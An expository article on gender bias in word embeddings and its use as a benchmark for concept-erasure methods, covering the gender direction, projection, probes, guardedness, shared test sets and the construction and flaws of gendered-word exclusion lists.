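# Gender bias in word representations as a test case for concept erasure

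## Word vectors, the gender direction and what erasure means

Concept erasure is a family of methods for removing one chosen property from the vectors that a language model uses for words and texts, while keeping the rest. The function that does this is called an eraser. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one widely used eraser, gives two reasons for erasing concepts. The first is fairness, because a classifier that makes decisions about people should not be able to use their gender or race. The second is research into how models work, because removing a property and observing what changes in the output shows whether the model relied on it.

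Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, call gender bias the most researched unwanted social bias in word representations, both as a problem in its own right and as a test case for removing information. Researchers usually set aside words such as "queen", whose definition includes gender, treat the gender association of all other words as unjustified bias, and test whether the eraser removes it.

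### Words as vectors

A word representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers, commonly 50 to 1,000, that stands for a word. Treated as a vector, the list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. The numbers come from text alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace this approach to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Their example is "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is good sauteed with garlic and superb over rice and has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green.

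A program can do the same by counting. In text from Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, which gives "cherry" the vector (442, 8, 2). For "digital" the same three counts are (5, 1683, 1670), and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). To compare two such vectors one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

This is the dot product, and it is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places. It also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words have long ones, so the usual measure of similarity divides by both lengths. What results is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

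cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018, while "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

Raw counts make long vectors that consist mostly of zeros. The program word2vec instead learns short vectors by prediction. It starts with random vectors and goes through a body of text, and at each word it shifts that word's vector slightly towards those of nearby words and away from those of words drawn at random. The vectors of two words that appear near the same words therefore move in the same directions and end up close together, even if the two words never appear side by side. GloVe, the other embedding common in work on gender, starts from ratios of co-occurrence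 probabilities.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers don't mention a nurse's gender when it is the one they expect. Simply counting these pairings would make nursing look like a man's job. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", because it depends on all the contexts in which the word appears, not on that phrase alone.

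Word2vec and GloVe produce static representations, in which each word has one vector regardless of the sentence. In a contextual model such as BERT, the vector depends on the sentence, so a word that occurs fifty times has fifty vectors. The geometry described below applies to both.

### The gender direction

Differences between vectors carry meaning as well. The sum king − man + woman lands near "queen", although Jurafsky and Martin warn that the nearest vector of all is usually one of the input words, which the procedure has to rule out by hand. If the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen", that step can serve as a direction for gender. The simplest version is

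g = he − she

and every word w then has a score, w·g. It is positive for words on the "he" side and negative for words on the "she" side. (Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract the other way round, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.) According to Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, the first methods for reducing gender bias in embeddings all rested on this score as their definition of bias: the further a word lies along the direction, the more biased it is.

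A single word pair gives an unreliable estimate of the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that differences such as grandmother − grandfather and gal − guy are not parallel. Some words have additional meanings: "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, while "grandmother" cannot. Each pair also has associations of its own, and any finite body of text adds noise. They therefore took ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, herself–himself and her–his), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of first names (Mary–John), and the four pairs female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy. From the ten difference vectors they computed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. It explained most of the variance, far more than any other component,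 whereas for ten random vectors the share explained declines gradually from one component to the next. Their gender direction, g, is this first component scaled to length 1.

They also checked the pairs against human opinion. Crowd workers listed words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that they considered stereotypical, such as "sewing". Testing whether a word's vector is closer to "she" or to "he" sorted 92% of the first list correctly and 89% of the second. Bolukbasi and colleagues rightly read these figures as a sign that the pairs capture the ordinary notion of gender. But because the "she" and "he" pair picks up definition and stereotype about equally well, we can't tell from a word's position between them whether it is gendered by definition or by stereotype. Treating "waitress" and "sewing" differently therefore requires a separate list of explicitly gendered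 words.

Given g, removing a word's gender component is one line of arithmetic. For a g of length 1,

w′ = w − (w·g)g

The number w·g measures how far w reaches along g, (w·g)g is the part of w that lies along g, and the subtraction leaves the part at right angles to it. Suppose the space has only two dimensions, with g = (1, 0), and a word has the vector (−0.3, −0.6). Then w·g = −0.3 × 1 + −0.6 × 0 = −0.3, which puts the word on the "she" side. Its gender component is (−0.3, 0), and

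w′ = (−0.3, −0.6) − (−0.3, 0) = (0, −0.6)

The new vector has a score of zero on g, and its second coordinate is unchanged. In a 300-dimensional embedding, the other 299 dimensions would stay the same. A second word at (0.3, −0.6) would map to the same point, so two words that differ only along g become indistinguishable. This operation is called a projection, and many erasers are projections that remove more directions or better-chosen ones.

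### Probes and their baselines

Researchers usually test whether a property remains after such an operation by training a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. For gender, researchers label a set of words male or female, train the classifier on some of their vectors and count how many of the remaining words it classifies correctly.

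The most common probe is linear. It learns weights a and a constant b, computes a·x + b for a vector x, and classifies x as male if the result is positive. The boundary between the classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and still uses it as a baseline for newer designs.

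A probe's accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with what guessing would score without the vectors. If 90 of 100 words are male-biased, a rule that always answers "male" is right 90% of the time. This score, equal to the share of the largest class, is called the majority-class baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only if it beats both this baseline and a classifier that sees only the prompt text. Gender tests normally use classes of equal size. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which reports gender erasure on GloVe vectors, chance is 50% for two classes and 33.3% for three, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance for a two-class probe but well above chance for a three-class probe.

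A probe can also fail because it is the wrong kind of classifier. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show a picture of four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane, where diagonally opposite clusters share a label. If the male words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the female words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups. A nonlinear classifier can separate them by multiplying the two coordinates, since the product is positive for every male word and negative for every female word.

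Real embeddings show the same gap. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) applied its linear eraser to GloVe, and the accuracy of a linear classifier on male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with a single hidden layer still reached 85.0% on the erased vectors. Comparing a linear classifier with a small network is also a standard check outside the study of gender. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it in looking for a signal of truth in answers to medical questions. If the network does much better than the linear probe, a straight boundary does not capture the whole signal.

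### Guardedness

A failed probe is evidence about only one classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues generalized this kind of failure into a condition on the vectors themselves. Take a set of vectors x₁, …, xₘ, each with a label zᵢ (here, male-biased or female-biased), and a class H of classifiers. The set is *guarded* for the label with respect to H if no classifier in H can predict zᵢ from xᵢ better than guessing the majority class. An eraser r is a guarding function if the changed vectors r(x₁), …, r(xₘ) are guarded. When H is the set of all linear classifiers, the vectors are *linearly guarded*. The eraser should also disturb the vectors as little as possible for other uses. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, since turning every word into the zero vector would satisfy the definition.

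The condition is always relative to H, and it is stronger when H is a larger class. The 49.3% and 85.0% above come from the same set of vectors under two choices of H. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a trade-off between existing methods: linear methods have guarantees, but only against linear probes, while nonlinear methods remove more in practice but lack formal guarantees and often damage the rest of the representation.

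The meaning of "better" has changed since 2020. The original definition counts correct answers. *LEACE* instead uses loss, a penalty that grows with how wrong each prediction is, and requires that no linear predictor achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness in this form holds exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. A linear score averaged over a class equals the score of the class's mean, so if the means coincide, every linear score has the same average for male words as for female words. Any improvement in its predictions for some words is then offset by worse predictions for others.

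The two definitions give different results for the four clusters. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so if the clusters are of equal size, the vectors are linearly guarded in the later sense. They are not guarded under the 2020 definition, because a line that labels the corner at (1, 1) male and everything else female gets three of the four clusters right, which is 75% against a baseline of 50%. The line's error on the fourth cluster is large, and the size of an error affects a loss function but not an accuracy score.

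In practice, an eraser has to estimate the class means from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee then holds for that sample, but not automatically for new data.

### Erasing and debiasing

Guardedness precisely defines one goal of erasure, which is that nothing, or at least nothing in H, can predict the erased property. People who worry about gender in embeddings often want instead to remove unwanted associations and keep legitimate ones.

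Early work removed gender from word vectors for different purposes. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. He then subtracted the he–she and man–woman directions from every word in the vocabulary, to see what networks of meaning would look like without patterns that map onto gender. This moved "guy" from the 1,826th nearest word to "she" to about the sixth. That result suited Schmidt's question, but it would have been damage for Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wanted "father" to stay close to "man". They also wanted "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she", and gender associations among neutral words to shrink, so they removed the gender component only from words that they classed as neutral.

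An embedding can meet either aim, debiasing or erasure, and fail the other. If "queen" is female and "nurse" is neutral, the embedding may be free of bias in the sense of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but a probe will easily detect gender in "queen". A projection can also set the gender score of "nurse" to zero yet leave the word near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", where its female associations had placed it. Gonen and Goldberg conclude from such cases that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it, and that removing the direction mostly hides the bias. If nothing could predict the association, a word's neighbours could not reveal it either, and erasure would achieve this part of debiasing, but the failure of a linear probe falls far short of showing that nothing can predict it.

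The gender test uses the removal of gender information as a measure of debiasing. Levy and colleagues describe the customary step of excluding words such as "man" and "queen" to examine only unjustified gender bias. The test then treats all remaining gender association as unwanted, so an eraser that removes it has also debiased the embedding. This holds only if the remaining association is unjustified and the classifier would detect any that the eraser left behind.

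## Why gender became the standard property to remove

Levy and colleagues call gender the most researched social bias. It is studied both as a problem to solve and as a test case for erasure. Someone who wants to reduce harm would start with the bias that does the most damage, but testing an erasure method requires a property that is easy to define, easy to label and possible to check against something outside the vectors. Gender meets these requirements unusually well, which explains much of its popularity.

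### Three early studies

After removing gender from his word vectors in 2015, Schmidt looked for pairs in which a word used mostly of men and a word used mostly of women were now each other's nearest neighbour. He found 377. The list starts with expected pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "uncle" and "aunt", and goes on to "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosophy" and "sociology".

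Bolukbasi and colleagues, working independently of Schmidt, started from the harm that biased embeddings could cause. They imagine a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory listed 127 student pages that were nearly identical apart from the names. A search engine that judged relevance with word embeddings would rank the page of a student named John above that of one named Mary, because the embedding places computing terms closer to men's names. They did not test a real search engine.

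*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; journal version 2017) tested whether embeddings reproduce the prejudices that psychologists measure in people. It adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people respond faster when they pair things they already associate, by replacing reaction times with cosines between word vectors. In GloVe, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. The difference between the two groups of names had an effect size of 1.41, on a measure whose maximum is 2. The tendency of men's names to be near career words and women's names near family words had an effect size of 1.81. Both the racial and the gender associations were strong, so strength alone can't explain why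 work on word vectors settled on gender.

### Matched pairs and a single direction

The gender direction relies on pairs of words whose definitions differ mainly in gender. English has many of these but nothing comparable for race. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to use first names instead, and some of the African American names in the original psychological test were too rare even in GloVe's training text of 840 billion words. They dropped those names, along with an equal number of European American ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the difference between "minorities" and "whites" and got "parliamentarian", "advocate" and "deputy" at one end and "butler", "footballer" and "socialite" at the other. But these two words differ in more than race, because "minorities" can also mean parliamentary minorities and "whites" can mean egg whites.

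Pairs are more useful still if they all point roughly the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled their ten difference vectors d₁, …, d₁₀ to length 1. The first principal component is then the unit vector g for which the sum

(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

is largest, and the share of variance that it explains is this sum divided by 10. Ten parallel differences would give a share of 100%. Ten differences at right angles to one another would give every component 10%, and random vectors in 300 dimensions come fairly close to that. (For the comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged over 1,000 draws of ten random vectors.) Each term in the sum is the squared cosine of the angle between one pair and g. Since the first component of the real pairs explains more than half of the variance, a typical pair lies less than 45° from the gender direction.

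That is good agreement for such messy data, but gender may also be represented elsewhere in the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues hypothesize that this one component captures gender, and they add that the gender subspace could have more dimensions. The calculation also depends entirely on the ten pairs. In the teaching reviews he studied, Schmidt found female-leaning words that had no real male-leaning counterpart. "Unbalanced", "unprofessionally", "invasive" and "unsafe" all had "inappropriate" as their nearest male-leaning word, and gender explained little of their distance from it. He takes this to mean that students have a richer vocabulary for calling women unprofessional than for calling men unprofessional. A list of matched pairs can easily miss such an association.

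### Agreement with people and with employment figures

Testing an eraser requires labels, and for gender, researchers can check whether labels taken from the word vectors match people's judgments. Bolukbasi and colleagues used each of ten word pairs, such as she–he, to sort crowd workers' lists of definitional and stereotypical words, each with 50 female and 50 male words. Of the twenty accuracies, eighteen lie between 83% and 93%. The exceptions, both 75%, are Mary–John on the definitional words and female–male on the stereotypes. The female–male result is less surprising given that even "male" lies on the "she" side of the gender direction, possibly because of phrases such as "male nurse". The Mary–John result is a single case, but it suggests that names mark a property less reliably than pronouns do, which matters for race because researchers have mostly names to work with.

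For occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues could compare degrees of stereotyping. Ten workers judged each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, which gave it a rating from 0 to 10. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the occupations' positions along the she–he direction was 0.51, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this strong, but "moderate" would be fairer, because many occupations must rank quite differently on the two lists. The workers all lived in the United States and were asked about their culture's stereotypes rather than their own biases, because people agree more about stereotypes and may find them easier to discuss.

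Word2vec, trained on Google News, and GloVe, trained on web pages, rank occupations similarly by gender association, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the same two embeddings with a different measure of gender association. They found a correlation of 0.88 using Pearson's coefficient, which compares the values themselves instead of their ranks. Gender labels from one embedding should therefore mostly suit another, which is useful for building a test set.

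The most striking check uses employment figures. For each occupation word w, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues computed

s(w) = (mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x))

where a runs over eight female words such as "she", "woman" and "sister", b runs over eight male words such as "he", "man" and "brother", and x runs over all sixteen. An occupation with an average cosine of 0.25 to the female words and 0.19 to the male words, and a standard deviation of 0.04, would score 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5. They computed this score for 50 occupations and compared it with the percentage of women in each, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2015. The Pearson correlation was 0.90, so a straight line through the scores accounts for 81% of the variation in the share of women. The same procedure on 50 first names that both men and women have, compared with the 1990 census,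 gave 0.84.

The occupation figure is somewhat imprecise because GloVe has no vectors for phrases. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and drop the job titles they couldn't shorten. The figures of 0.90 and 0.51 also don't show that embeddings follow employment more closely than stereotype, because the two studies used different occupations, measures and kinds of correlation. Still, 0.90 is far too high to be an accident of the word list, so the gender score does track something real. That doesn't establish whether an eraser should remove an association that mirrors employment.

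In principle, the same check could be done for race, since the Bureau also publishes the percentage of black Americans in each occupation, as Aylin Caliskan mentions in Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*. But it would need a set of words that represent race as "she", "he" and the other fourteen represent gender. For race, the 2016 draft instead used a hiring experiment in which economists had sent out nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names, and found that candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the European American names from that experiment lay closer to pleasant words. Both results favored European American names, but this is one comparison between two groups of names, whereas the occupations give fifty points along a scale.

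### Two classes

Researchers have also treated gender as having two values, which makes erasure simpler. A linear eraser has to give all classes the same mean. The means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions, so removing those directions is enough. Erasing five religions can therefore require removing four directions, while erasing binary gender requires removing only the direction from the male mean to the female mean.

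Nonlinear methods also need more computation when a property has more classes. The eraser in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* works by making the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class, and it measures the mismatch one pair of classes at a time, so two classes require one comparison and five require ten. Evaluation is also easier with two classes. Saillenfest (2026) chose the two fairness scores in *MUtE*, a method that pairs erasure with the generation of counterfactual texts, because they suit properties with two values.

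Levy and colleagues faced a choice between erasers when removing grammatical information, but not when removing gender. For gender, they could use RLACE, an existing eraser that removes a single binary property. Grammatical information, their other test case, includes several properties, such as tense and person, and each can have several values. They had no ready-made eraser for this, so they extended an existing one in two ways. One extension did better on the probes, and the second did better on their other measure.

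### The test sets that later papers share

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trace the prominence of concept erasure to applications such as removing binary gender labels from GloVe. (They mean erasure from representations. For image generators the same term covers a different activity. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for those, tests the removal of objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and logos, and looks at gender and ethnicity only to see whether the removal has made the images more biased.)

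Once a few papers had used gender, researchers had a practical reason to keep using it, since they had to show that a new eraser beat the old ones on the same data. The GloVe test set in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* comes from a 2023 paper on another eraser. It contains 21,996 of GloVe's 150,000 most frequent words, classed as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The other gender test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with each person's gender and occupation. The full collection is no longer public, so the paper uses a version with about 98% of it, also taken from earlier work on erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also compares its linear eraser with two older ones on these biographies.

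Four recent papers on nonlinear erasure use these test sets:

| Work | Year | Gender | Other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* | 2025 | GloVe words, Bias in Bios | Race, by dialect of tweets |
| Akbari and colleagues | 2026 | Bias in Bios | Race, by dialect of tweets (two sets) |
| Saillenfest | 2026 | GloVe words, Bias in Bios | Race, by dialect of tweets; religion, in online comments |
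| Simai and colleagues | 2026 | Bias in Bios | Race, by dialect of tweets (two sets) |

Gender and race both appear in every row of the table, and religion appears once, so on texts gender is no longer clearly ahead of race. Gender is the only property in the table tested on single words, which fits Levy and colleagues' original claim about word representations. The labels in the race tests record whether a tweet is in African American English or Standard American English. Simai and colleagues point out that this is a proxy for race, not something the writers reported about themselves. The religion set has five classes and is the only one in the table with more than two groups of people.

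### What a binary label leaves out

The two-valued gender label that simplifies this work excludes non-binary people, as *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev and colleagues, 2021) argues at length. According to the summary in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), Dev and colleagues use "erasure" to mean invalidating or obscuring non-binary identities, which is nearly the opposite of the engineers' sense. They describe a cycle in which language applications trained on binary-gendered text reflect the misgendering and erasure of non-binary people. They also report that embeddings lack meaningful representations of words associated with non-binary people, which one can see by comparing the neighbours of those words with the neighbours of binary terms.

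If that is right, adding a class to the gender test would not be enough, because the vectors for the new class's words would already be poor. The three-class GloVe set does not address the objection either, because its third class holds words that lean neither male nor female, rather than words for a third gender.

Some of the researchers have seen the problem. Schmidt's title refers to rejecting the gender binary, but at the end of his post he asks whether he has done so in the usual sense and answers "No". He writes that his method lets us "hyperfixate on gender". Saillenfest acknowledges that his experiments draw gender, race and religion from a restricted set of labels, and that cultural, ethical and legal differences often prevent agreement on how to define them, but he still uses the labels. This is defensible when testing a method, because whether an eraser removes the difference between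 two labelled groups doesn't depend on whom the labels omit. It is much harder to defend when researchers go on to claim that their eraser makes decisions fair with respect to gender, because the experiment compared only women with men.

A related complaint is that researchers chose gender because it was convenient, not because it mattered most. Bolukbasi and colleagues give reasons why gender bias matters and say their approach may apply to other biases. But they also found strong racial stereotypes in the same embedding, called the matter subtle and left it to future work. Levy and colleagues openly use gender as a simple test case. The complaint seems largely correct about why gender came first. The argument from harm applies to race as much as to gender, so it can't explain the choice, but the convenience of word pairs, a single direction and two classes can.

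Convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing a test case, but it affects how well the results generalize. A property that has two values and lies mostly along one direction is close to the best case for an eraser that works by projection. If such an eraser fails on gender, for example because a small neural network can still recover the labels, it will probably fail on more complex properties too. Success on gender is weaker evidence that the eraser will work on properties such as religion or dialect, which may not have the same simple geometry.

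## Which words are set aside as explicitly gendered

Because explicitly gendered words are far fewer than neutral ones, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed only the gendered words and treated the rest of the vocabulary as neutral. Most words were therefore classed as neutral without anyone considering them individually. Their list exempted words from debiasing. Later studies also use such lists to exclude words from the evaluation, so a mistake in the list can affect both what an eraser changes and how researchers judge the eraser.

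### A dictionary search and a hand filter

Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They discarded entries that contained capital letters, digits or punctuation, or that had 20 or more characters, which left 26,377 words and short phrases. They looked these up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and selected every word whose definition contained "female", "male", "woman", "man", "girl", "boy" or one of eight family terms such as "sister" and "husband". If a word had several senses, they used the definition of the most frequent one.

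The search returned hundreds of words, some of them neutral, such as "mating", whose definition mentions pairing a male and a female. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore went through the results by hand and kept 218. With web search in mind, they counted any doubtful word as neutral, including all clothing. "Vest" is neutral even though its definition describes a men's undergarment, because people of every gender wear vests.

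They call the choice of words subjective, and the list reflects this. They give "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as examples of words with exceptions, since some women have beards, men have small amounts of estrogen and some Jewish congregations recognize female rabbis. Under their rule all three should be neutral, but the list leaves out only "rabbi" and includes the other two. It also includes "feminism", "obstetrics", "dowry" and "viagra", which are about women or men but don't refer to a woman or a man.

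Some entries are odd. "Mare" and "stallion" belong on the list, but Bolukbasi and colleagues also include "deer" and "lion", presumably because the dictionary mentions the male's antlers and mane. After removing the gender component from all neutral-listed words, they had a program search for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". It returned elephant–lion and deer–elk. Of the ten crowd workers who rated each pair, none found elephant–lion an appropriate analogy and one accepted deer–elk. "Lion" could pair with "elephant" only because the list had exempted it, since two neutral-listed words both score zero on the gender direction and can't form such a pair.

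The same exemption leaves some stereotypes in place. "Housewife", "handyman", "ballerina", "diva" and "hostess" are all on the list, and each is gendered by definition but also heavily stereotyped. Debiasing reduced the share of the top 150 analogies that most workers judged stereotypical from 19% to 6%, or nine pairs. All nine remaining pairs, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer, diva–superstar and maid–housekeeper, contain a word that the list exempts from debiasing.

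The list omits the counterparts of many of its words. It includes "actress", "waitress", "heroine" and "goddess", but not "actor", "waiter", "hero" or "god". Leaving out "actor" is defensible because people now use it for women too. But leaving out "hero" means the test treats its male lean as a stereotype, while treating the female lean of "heroine" as part of its meaning. The list also includes "baritone" but not "soprano", and "housewife" is explicitly gendered while "homemaker" is neutral.

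### Extending the list to three million words

The full Google News embedding has 3 million entries, too many to check by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the 218 gender-specific words from the rest of the 26,377 and ran it on the remaining entries. It labelled 6,231 of them as gender-specific, bringing the total to 6,449. The classifier added only words from outside the original 26,377, so a frequent word such as "hero" stayed neutral even if the classifier would have labelled it gender-specific.

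Two scores for this classifier, from tests on held-out words, look hard to reconcile. Its balanced accuracy was 95.12%, but its F-score was only 0.627, where 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of gendered words that the classifier finds and the share of neutral words that it leaves alone. The F-score is

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of gendered words it finds, FP the number of neutral words it wrongly flags and FN the number of gendered words it misses. Correctly ignored neutral words do not enter this formula at all.

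The F-score is much lower than the balanced accuracy because neutral words outnumber gendered ones by 120 to 1. Suppose a classifier finds 199 of the 218 gendered words and wrongly flags 217 of the 26,159 neutral ones. It is right on 91.3% of the gendered words and 99.2% of the neutral ones, so its balanced accuracy is 95.2%. Its F-score is only 398 / (398 + 217 + 19) = 0.63, because more than half of the words it flags are neutral, even though its error rate on neutral words is below 1%. The real counts may have been different, since Bolukbasi and colleagues reweighted the examples and tuned the classifier separately for the balanced score. They also report an ordinary accuracy of well over 99%, but labeling every word neutral would already give 99.2%.

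The F-score is the more informative of the two measures for an exclusion list, because every word wrongly flagged as gendered is left out of debiasing. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, object that the classifier's mistakes carry over into the debiased embedding. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, describe the worst case, in which a stereotypical word is classified as gendered and stays as biased as before. If about 63% of the classifier's additions were right, some 2,300 neutral words would have been left out of debiasing. Most would be rare, though, and the usual tests cover only frequent words.

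The published list also differs from the one in the paper. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues provide the 218 words and a full list of 1,441 in *Debiaswe*, the code that accompanies their work. The full list is less than a quarter as long as the paper's list of 6,449, and they don't explain the difference there. Anyone who downloads the list to repeat the experiment therefore starts with a different set of exempted words.

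### Gendered words that slip through

Gonen and Goldberg wanted to know how much bias remained after debiasing, so they removed the words on the published lists from the vocabulary before looking for biased words. The most female-biased words that remained were "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy". The most male-biased were "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman".

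The test is meant for words like "petite" and "sassy". "Mums" is an omission, since the hand-made list includes "mom", "moms", "mommy" and "mama" but not the British form. "Bra" remains because of the clothing rule. "Breastfeeding" is harder to explain, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use nursing a baby as an example of a gender-specific meaning. Whether such associations are unjustified is a separate question, but a researcher who found "mums" close to "breastfeeding" after debiasing would be unlikely to call it a stereotype.

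The leftover gendered words probably don't account for much of what Gonen and Goldberg found. They used the 500 most biased words on each side, and those at the lower end include "watercolors", "sew" and "diets" for women and "playable", "grinning" and "knee surgery" for men, none of which is gendered by definition. The leftovers are concentrated at the top of the ranking, so readers see them first, and they would be a more serious problem for a study that used only the 20 or 50 most biased words.

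Gonen and Goldberg compared two debiased embeddings, one from Bolukbasi and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues, and removed a different list of explicitly gendered words from each. This left 26,189 words in the first vocabulary and 47,698 in the second. Most of the gap comes from the filter for capitals, digits and punctuation rather than from the lists, since the list for the second embedding has only 446 words. The filter removes nearly half of the 50,000 most frequent Google News entries but at most 2,302 of those in the second embedding, presumably because its vocabulary was already in lower case. The 500 most biased words are therefore a more extreme selection in the second embedding, about 1 in 95 words instead of 1 in 52. A difference between the two embeddings' scores may reflect the vocabulary as well as the debiasing method.

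### Other ways of sorting the words

Zhao and colleagues also sort words by their WordNet definitions, but into male, female and neutral. They train new vectors rather than correcting finished ones, using a method called GN-GloVe that reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender. Training pushes the listed male and female words apart in that coordinate and keeps gender out of the other coordinates of neutral words. The method needs no separate classifier, but it still depends on the male and female lists, which have 223 words each.

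Their own test shows how much depends on whether a word is listed. Each question presents four pairs of words and asks which pair relates to each other as "he" and "she" do. One pair differs in gender by definition (waiter–waitress), one by stereotype (doctor–nurse), and the other two have nothing to do with gender (such as dog–cat). Zhao and colleagues combined 22 definitional pairs with 20 stereotypical ones to get 440 questions. Two of the definitional pairs, which appear in 40 questions, were not among the words used to train GN-GloVe. The figures are the percentage of questions for which each embedding favored the definitional pair:

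| Embedding | All 440 questions | The 40 with unlisted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unchanged | 80.2 | 57.5 |
| GloVe, debiased as in Bolukbasi and colleagues | 84.1 | 25 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 75 |

The two unlisted pairs are evidently harder, since even unchanged GloVe does worse on them. But GloVe debiased by the older method falls to 25%, which is chance among four pairs. This is probably because these words were missing from its exclusion list too, so debiasing removed the gender that is part of their meaning. Two pairs are very little evidence, but this is what one would expect when a gendered word is missing from the list.

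Kaneko and Bollegala use a more elaborate scheme that divides words into feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotypical. They took the feminine and masculine words from Zhao and colleagues. Two annotators selected the 1,031 neutral words from the 3,000 most frequent English words, and the 166 stereotypical words are professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Kaneko and Bollegala want to keep gender information where it is useful. They expect "beard" to be close to male nouns and "bikini" to female ones, and argue that a recommendation system, for instance, would benefit from this. Under the clothing rule of Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, "bikini" is neutral, so its association with female nouns counts as bias.

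In practice, the four groups amount to three. The training objective of Kaneko and Bollegala penalizes neutral and stereotypical words in exactly the same way, for any component along the gender direction:

L = Σ (g·w)², summed over all neutral and stereotypical words w

The distinction affects how one describes the words, but not what the method is meant to do with them. The four lists together contain only 1,643 of the 322,636 words in the vocabulary. For the rest, the outcome depends on how the trained network processes their vectors.

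Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Inferring Gender*, tested how reliably dictionaries can be used to identify gendered nouns. Their program looks up a noun's first four definitions, counts the male and female words in them and labels the noun by whichever is more common. They ran it on nouns from 1,000 Wikipedia articles and checked by hand 515 that it had labeled as gendered using at least one of three dictionaries. Of these, 310 were neutral. The program got 63% of the nouns right with WordNet alone, which both Bolukbasi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used for their lists, and 84% with a majority vote of all three dictionaries.

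The 515 nouns are a hard sample, because the ones that no dictionary marked as gendered are missing. On a list of 134 mostly unambiguous nouns WordNet reached 83%. The errors are still instructive:

- The combined program labelled "nurse" and "soprano" feminine, because the definitions repeat the traditional association. An exclusion list made this way would set aside the very stereotypes that the test is meant to catch.
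- WordNet defines a widow as a woman whose husband is dead, and the two gendered words cancel out.
- A businessman, according to WordNet, is a person engaged in business, so Bartl and Leavy had to add a rule for words ending in "-man".
- "Colt" is a young male horse or a make of pistol. The word is on the list of 218, which has room for only one of the two meanings.

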